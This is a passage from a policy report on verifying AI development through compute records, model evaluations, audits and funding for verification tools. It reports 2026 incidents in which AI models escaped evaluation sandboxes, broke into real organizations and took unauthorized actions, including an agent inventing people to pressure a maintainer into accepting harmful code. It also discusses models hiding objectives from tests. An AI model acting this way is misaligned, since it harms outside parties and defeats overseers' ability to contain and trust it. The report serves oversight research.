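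The United States briefly tried a version of this. Besides requiring reports on large clusters, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and told American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, but it ended before it was clear whether the reports would stay accurate if companies had a reason to lie.

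European and Californian rules now place the main duties on developers. Their thresholds count training compute but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 100 times as much compute by trying many answers or reasoning for longer, while staying below both thresholds. Cloud records could capture this additional compute because customers pay for chip-hours whether they use them to train a model or to run one.

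The US has since begun regulating cloud computing again, through export controls. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to ship certain chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. An operator may also need one to start serving such a firm with chips it already has, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. To comply, the operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing they use. This gives Washington a reason to demand those records from data centres in Malaysia, even though there is no longer a federal duty to report large clusters in the US.

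## Model evaluations: government institutes, commercial testers and their failures

Cloud records can show that a customer used enough computing to train a large model, but they don't show what the model can do, which some proposed rules depend on. Scher and Thiergart discuss an arrangement in which states would approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before a developer could go ahead. Much of the evidence would come from model evaluations. A rule could also require tests during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware that could prove a developer had run particular automated tests at regular intervals. A regulator could then halt a run when the model acquired a forbidden ability.

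### The right model and unseen questions

A pass means little if the developer submits a weaker model than the one it trained. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test with confidential computing and confirming that the code and weights match those in training or deployment. Combined with the hashes in Shavit's design, the check could work as follows:

1. At the end of training, the chips save a hash of the weights.
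2. For the test, a protected area of memory loads the model and hashes its weights again.
3. After release, the servers that run the model attest to the hash of the weights they have loaded.
4. The verifier compares the three hashes.

The check is strict enough to flag legitimate changes too. Developers often compress a model's weights or fine-tune it after testing, and both produce a new hash. The rule would have to specify which changes require a new test.

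The attestation would also have to cover the filters and other software around the model, because products with the same weights can behave differently. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but that the generally available Fable blocks work that Mythos allows. A test of one could therefore mislead a regulator about the other.

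Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a case in which a developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. If the 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would typically score about 10 points above the average.

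Even a secret test of the right model can miss an ability or objective that the model hides. If a model completes a dangerous task, the tester knows that it can. But *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model hiding something during the test gives the same answers as one that never had it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the test never fails a model without one. If models with hidden objectives also always pass, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the test catches half of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 5.3%.

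Access to the model's internal activity could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers using this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers usually can't repeat such work because developers don't give them the weights.

### How each side can keep its secrets

In an ordinary test, either the developer gives the tester its weights or the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, so one of them has to risk exposing something it wants to protect. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried to avoid this choice in a pilot with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic.

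The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how each organization put its material on its own server, along with a fake version that the other side could use while writing test code. Both sides then read and approved the code. A protected area on a rented H100 ran GPT-2 on the five rows, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the test, and shut down.

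The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the computation and delivering the results took 71 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the test. The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. It did not test whether either would trust the system with something valuable, and the researcher could see GPT-2's full design. Harack's claim that the approach already works is fair for the procedure, but this pilot is not enough to show that the approach is secure.

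*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August a pilot in which Google used real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it on questions that no model had ever processed, which MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had kept in reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

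The protection still relied heavily on Google. Its design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the testers could not inspect some of Google's code, because rebuilding the model from open software would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but a rival state probably would not. Moving the test to another company's cloud would remove part of the problem.

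Neither pilot's technical report describes a check that the tested weights matched those the developer serves to customers. The technique keeps a test secret, and a verifier would need to add the hash comparison to establish that the weights are authentic.

Private donors and companies paid for much of PySyft's development. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits several years of support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and earlier money from Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others. The British and Singaporean institutes were early users, giving the builders a realistic public customer before any law required the tool.

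### Who tests, and on whose terms

The UK institute is part of the British government, but developers give it access voluntarily. Anthropic has given its researchers systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The institute can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what the model itself can do. In April, after the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Britain's technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

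Companies can end voluntary access at any time. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Weeks earlier, the institute had published an account of unauthorized actions by Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. Only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organizations and still let the institute test it.

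The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement did not list the models or the findings, so the number is evidence that CAISI had access, but not of how thorough the tests were or whether they changed any developer's plans.

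CAISI can also test in classified settings and draw on experts from across the government. Classified testing suits questions about weapons, but outsiders cannot check the results. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its agreements are meant to improve the government's understanding of international AI competition, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to give it an unreleased model. Political control can also change the terms for US developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

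METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has no government backing and depends on developers for access. Anthropic has discussed giving it every transcript from a set of failed tests and permission to query the relevant models. This is more access than an ordinary customer gets, but Anthropic decides whether to offer it.

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, sells its services to the developers whose models it tests. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. A company with that much capital can build elaborate test environments quickly, but it needs to keep those developers as clients.

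Evaluation tools pass between public and private testers. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations. In their account of the 2024 pilot, the OpenMined team and its partners at Anthropic listed Inspect, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval among the tools that could run in a protected area. This is modest evidence that Inspect has spread, since they could list a tool without using it. Free software suits public funding because each new user costs the institute almost nothing, and outsiders can read the code before they rely on it. Irregular, a private developer, says the British government uses SOLVE, its framework for assessing cyber risks.

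### The failures of 2026

Several testers lost control of cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. In these tests, a model often has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the test environment must reliably contain the model.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models broke into three real organizations. The models were working in or with an environment that Irregular operated. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic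 and Irregular had left it on.

In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model put a malicious program online, and it ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two affected organizations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside company during a test by Irregular. Meta confirmed this to Fortune (2026) after another news outlet reported it. Irregular said it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). On 4 August, OpenAI reported another incident at Irregular, which involved OpenAI models and was separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to EDRM.

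The UK institute's failure happened on its own systems, where it had given models open internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, although some had limited effects outside the test.

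| | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by mistake | On by choice |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 6 of 141,006 reviewed | 10 of 122 |
| Earliest activity | April | 25 July |
| Discovery | 23–24 July, in a search of old records | 28 July, after a security alert |
| Harm found | Break-ins at three organizations | Limited effects, no lasting harm found |
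| Public disclosure | 30 July | 4 August |
| Remedy | More monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable |

The two rates are not comparable because Anthropic searched a very large and varied collection of tests, while the institute ran one difficult challenge with internet access. In some runs, the institute's prompt was also wrong and led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. These runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

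Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also began an audit and promised to publish a paper on safe testing, but gave no date. A critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular's account of the incidents gave no dates, did not name the people responsible for the fixes and included no criteria for checking them.

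### Whether ownership made a difference

Neither the public nor the private testers watched their running tests closely enough to stop a model that went outside them. Anthropic said checking all internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped. The UK institute said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

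The institute noticed within about three days, while the earliest break-ins in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for about three months. Public ownership is a weak explanation for the difference. A general security system, not built to supervise evaluations, caught the institute's agents because their traffic looked unusual, and a company could install the same system. Anthropic and the institute each took about a week to tell the public after finding the problem.

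The economic argument about hidden cost-cutting only partly fits these events. No evidence has emerged that Irregular left the connection open to save money. But incomplete contracts seem relevant, since Anthropic and Irregular both had a part in the test and neither made sure the network was closed. The UK institute avoided that division of responsibility by doing the work in-house, but its staff still set up some of the tasks wrongly. The institute was also slow to revisit an old decision, which is closer to what the theory predicts for public employees, although one case could have many other causes.

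Irregular's market position mattered more clearly than its status as a private company. Three competing developers used Irregular, so a fault in its test environments affected all three. A single government institute that tested every developer's models would create the same weakness. Several testers with separately built environments would limit the damage from any one mistake and could check one another's results.

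Ownership may matter more after a bad result. A commercial tester then risks losing a paying client, while a public institute can publish the result without losing income. But the UK institute can still lose access, as it did with Mythos 5.1, and if a developer refuses access, the institute loses the chance to find problems before release. Public money doesn't protect a tester from losing access unless the law also gives it a right to test.

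Both Anthropic and the UK institute sought an outside review from METR. When they announced their plans, Anthropic was still in talks with METR and the institute was still working out the scope. Each would therefore help decide what its reviewer could examine.

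## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment and the new audit laws

Anthropic and the UK institute each approached the reviewer that would examine their failures. Most companies choose their accountants the same way. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial that tested what changes when the company under audit loses that choice. The trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the air and water pollution of industrial plants.

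### Auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced these audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times, took measurements and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four qualified members, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report.

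Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mainly as a formality.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 stayed in the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

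1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

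The colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the usual system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

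### Why the reports improved

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully for the plants in the new system, so the improvement is more likely to have come from better incentives than from better firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with rechecks. Random assignment at the old price would not have paid for the measurements. The trial supports the prediction from economic theory that auditors report more violations when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them, but only for a system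 that also rechecked their work and later rewarded accuracy.

The experiment also did little to test how a state agency would run such a system. The research team assigned the auditors, and the central pool was money raised for the study. An agency would have to find the money every year and resist pressure from the plants. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, so better auditors did nothing about companies that avoided audits.

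### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest. Their funding comes mostly from philanthropy and developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are not enough to overcome this conflict, since the old system had all of these. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs from textile factories in ways that affect each part of the remedy.

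Random rechecks deter an auditor who has many clients better than one who has few. Suppose an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck. The chance that at least one is rechecked is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

An auditor who falsified reports on three AI developers would face a 49% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. Raising that chance to 89% would mean rechecking about 52% of audits. With so few large developers, an authority might as well recheck every audit, if it could find enough staff.

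Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialized non-profits and government institutes. METR has about 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. These organizations also specialize in different risks, with Apollo focusing on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. If only two of them can carry out a particular test, a developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will be randomly assigned, and a reason to stay on good terms with both.

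Secrecy also makes rechecks harder. In Gujarat, a technician could take another sample from the same outlet, but a second AI auditor would need access to the same weights, logs and staff. Each person with this access adds to the risk of a leak.

Some AI audits also lack a standard as clear as a pollution limit. Two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they are adequate. Training compute is more like pollution, because it is a quantity with legal thresholds. A second auditor could recalculate it from the records of a run, provided the developer had kept them and could not have altered them.

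### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Each level adds to the access required by the one below it.

| Level | Main access | Evidence about compute | Rough cost | Readiness, as expected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model through its programming interface, plus some internal documents | The company's statements about its training | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
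| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Records of how the company allocated its compute | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Detailed accounts with cryptographic proof of origin | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Chip attestation, tamper-evident logs and destructive tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

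An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, an auditor can discover careless work, or a safety policy that staff ignore, but not a training run the company has kept secret. AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors could expect to find a large hidden run. At AAL-4, auditors are meant to detect even fairly small hidden runs and to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation between countries such as the United States and China.

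Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard AAL-4 as infeasible today, and their dates for the upper two levels depend on prompt investment. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4 because that level needs hardware that can resist a state, and Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take years longer to become widespread.

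The rules on independence also become stricter. AAL-1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, and AAL-2 adds waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to take part, because the audit would need legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

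Many contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI companies or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organizations could gain from a larger market for audits.

### Alternatives to payment by the auditee

Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors who compete for developers' contracts will start to approve whatever they see, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They do not recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

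Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that interest extends only to losses they cover. If a developer exceeded a treaty's limit on training compute without causing any damage, nobody would file a claim, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for an audit of compliance with the limit.

A regulator's pool would be closest to the Gujarat trial, and a levy could fund it. A levy of 0.5% on a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, would raise $2.5 million. That is enough for two AAL-2 audits at the low end of the estimated cost.

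### What the new laws require

American lawmakers have so far mostly let companies pay their own auditors, the arrangement that researchers replaced in Gujarat. California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which are private auditors that the state has recognized as competent to assess AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire an IVO. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law, which takes effect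 on 1 January, a voluntary framework.

The second law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency, which can remove them for breaking the rules (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They cannot audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Reasonable pay from the client does not count as a conflict of interest.

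Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The developer still hires the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

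In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make audits compulsory for frontier developers. Developers would have to retain an IVO licensed by CAISI, the government's testing centre, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which could displace the Illinois audits. Transformer thought the bill unlikely to pass, because House Democrats were signalling strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

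In the European Union, a public body chooses the evaluator. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Act's original timetable had the Commission's enforcement powers over these models starting in August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission investigate when needed but does not set up a yearly audit of every developer.

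President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could legally break its promise by dismissing its auditor after a bad report.

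| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Public control over auditors | Compulsory for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Developer can do both | State agency recognizes IVOs and can suspend or remove them | No |
| California, AB 1405 | Developer can do both | Compulsory registration from 2029; agency can remove auditors | Not under this law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Rules on financial independence | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
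| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer chooses; Transformer does not report who pays | CAISI licenses IVOs | Yes, if enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission chooses | Commission appoints the experts | Only if the Commission opens an evaluation |
| White House accord | No legal rule | None in law | No |

The American states can punish a bad auditor, but none of these laws stops a developer from replacing a strict one. Banning fees that depend on the result only partly solves this problem, because an auditor paid the same for a favorable report as for an unfavorable one may still hope to be rehired next year.

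### Training compute or safety procedures

Compute determines which developers the Illinois law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow California's. But the audit tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the act is mainly about safety procedures. It requires developers to plan how they will secure unreleased weights, respond to serious incidents and manage the risks of using their models internally, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds transparency reports and whistleblower protection, but lists no duty to measure compute independently.

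An Illinois auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its procedures for every declared model without looking for undeclared ones. A developer that understated its compute might also appear to fall below the threshold and avoid the audit.

California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. These controls could include compute records if another state law required a developer to account for its computing, but neither of these laws does. The federal draft would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own plan. This would close a gap in Illinois law, which lets a developer make its audit easier by promising less. But Transformer's account of the draft mentions no duty to verify compute.

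The EU's rules come closest to covering compute. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used for training, and the Commission can demand the documents. Its experts could check the figures for consistency, but they would still depend on the developer's records. In the United States, verified compute allocation disclosures would bring compute within an audit's scope more directly. A developer would report what it used its computing for, and an auditor would check the report.

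None of these arrangements would satisfy a rival state, which would have no say in choosing the auditor. It would also have difficulty sending in its own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and that the United States can block transactions that give certain countries access to AI technology.

### Captured auditors and understaffed offices

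Critics of licensed private auditors fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their supervisors. SB 813's history gives some support to this fear. Under an early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have made certification very valuable to developers and given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers dropped the provision. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

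Other safeguards became weaker as the bills developed. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could give it a lenient audit and apply for a job there the day after finishing.

The usual reply is that a government office might do no better. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility. CAISI has far fewer resources than the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The federal draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, but it remained a draft. Even a well-staffed office needs access to the models, and Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Gujarat had a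 public inspection system before 1996 and brought in private auditors because that system was seen as a failure.

But staff shortages do not justify letting developers choose their auditors. In the Gujarat trial, private firms audited the plants under both systems, and the improvement came from changing who assigned, paid and checked them. A small public office could do the same for AI auditors without employing enough specialists to examine every model itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to check audit quality. This non-profit "auditor of auditors" would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

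Supervising auditors also costs money. California's agency expected to spend $5–10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That would pay for five to ten AAL-2 audits at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The final law lets the agency investigate an auditor after a complaint but does not tell it to repeat a random sample of audits. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for at least ten years, so a later rule could add rechecks that use this evidence.

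## Who funds AI verification tools now, and what the proposals would change

Auditors can examine the records a developer keeps, but catching a training run that nobody recorded requires equipment such as network taps and trusted machines. Few people are building this equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI, and calls even that count optimistic.

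### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, is best known for testing models, but the head of Amodo wants the British government to join existing verification projects through it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky early-stage research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The programme is about proving mathematically that an AI system will behave safely, which would not show a verifier how much computing a rival had done.

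The United States does not seem to have a dedicated programme either. IFP urges DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up research programmes on AI verification. It finds that no organization has a mandate to make sure the tools are ready when governments need them. It cites Project Vela as the precedent for DARPA's programme, and a programme on that scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

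The NSF could start without a new vote in Congress because it has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, an initiative for research that universities and companies cannot easily do by traditional methods. But IFP adds that the NSF should save its money if private donors fill the gap. That may be good advice for the NSF, but it also gives a public funder a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, as the theory of public goods predicts.

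The clearest case of public support for testing the equipment is in Europe, where Lucid Computing runs its pilot inside a government-funded research institute. The institute plans the test attacks and does not let Lucid review them in advance.

### Donors and investors

Philanthropic money is hard to add up because it often reaches the field through organizations that also do other work. For example, MATS and its unnamed funders supported the three studies of power readings, and Coefficient Giving helped pay for the software behind the double-blind model tests. IFP proposes that donors also fund prizes. It cites ZPrize, an industry-funded contest that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds rose by 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category.

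The sums invested in start-ups are more visible. On 4 November 2026, ACHETER-LOUER.FR (2026), a French property-marketing company that also buys cryptocurrency, announced that it had invested $249,992 in Lucid's funding round of about $13 million. According to the release, Lucid's other investors include Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund.

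Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reported that the round closed that day, but the French company's release confirms only its own purchase. It gives its stake as 0.24% on the assumption that Lucid completes the round in full, which implies a value for Lucid of

$249,992 ÷ 0.0024 ≈ $104 million

At that price, the $13 million would buy about an eighth of the company.

Lucid's customers buy engineering services and dedicated cloud computing. The company has about 15 staff and has signed its first commercial contracts, which it hopes to turn into a product it can sell repeatedly. Its technology is meant to prove where AI software runs and whether a deployed model is the one that was tested. That could appeal to governments, and also to banks or hospitals that must keep data in one country. The milestones that the new money should support include verification pilots with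 public-sector partners.

The round will not pay for the large chip purchases in an earlier plan. IFP puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million, so even the full $13 million would buy no more than four. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing to businesses that want to protect their own data and models, raised nearly twice as much, $24 million at a valuation of $300 million. Both companies fit the prediction that private investors fund products that ordinary customers buy, and neither round gives investors much reason to pay for protection against a hostile state.

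### From an open letter to a programme

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. They did not choose among the possible policies or specify who should pay for the tools, build them, hold them and read the results.

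IFP's programme, written partly in response, would give most of these jobs to an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by the AI industry and CAISI, the government's testing centre. The consortium would give grants, run prize contests, lend hardware to researchers and coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre where outsiders could check the work. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate some of the hardware.

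The most ambitious contest would give each team its own cluster of less than one megawatt. The teams, which could include AI companies and government institutes, would sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run only inference. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would produce evidence on deliberate cheating, which most of the laboratory studies lack. IFP concedes that no contest can match the attacks a major state would attempt, so it also wants intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre. Lucid is helping to develop the contest and could gain from it.

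IFP wants the consortium to agree on one complete design for a verifiable data centre, while Amodo wants many teams to build competing ones. A common design would be cheaper to test, but a flaw in it would appear at every site. Competing designs would also give a rival state a choice of systems.

IFP acknowledges in a footnote that US involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, but considers speed more important. In the earlier example of fast cheating, an agreement failed once the verifier saw more than a 3% chance that a device was rigged. So an American prototype could be finished early and still be of no use to China. IFP also suggests that each country develop its own tools while discussing common requirements, which suits an agreement between rivals better.

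### What Plan A would cost

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all parties could check on one another. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

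The summary gives no calculation for these figures, but Cankaya's estimates for network taps offer a comparison. For a data centre that costs $10 billion, they imply:

| Equipment | Share of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the data centre | Less than 0.01% | Less than $1 million |
| Taps between its chips | 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million |
| Plan A's verification hardware | 0.1–1% | $10–100 million |

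Plan A's range is therefore plausible for a system that includes some taps between the chips, though a more thorough system could cost more. The estimate also covers only hardware, not inspectors, research or any loss of speed.

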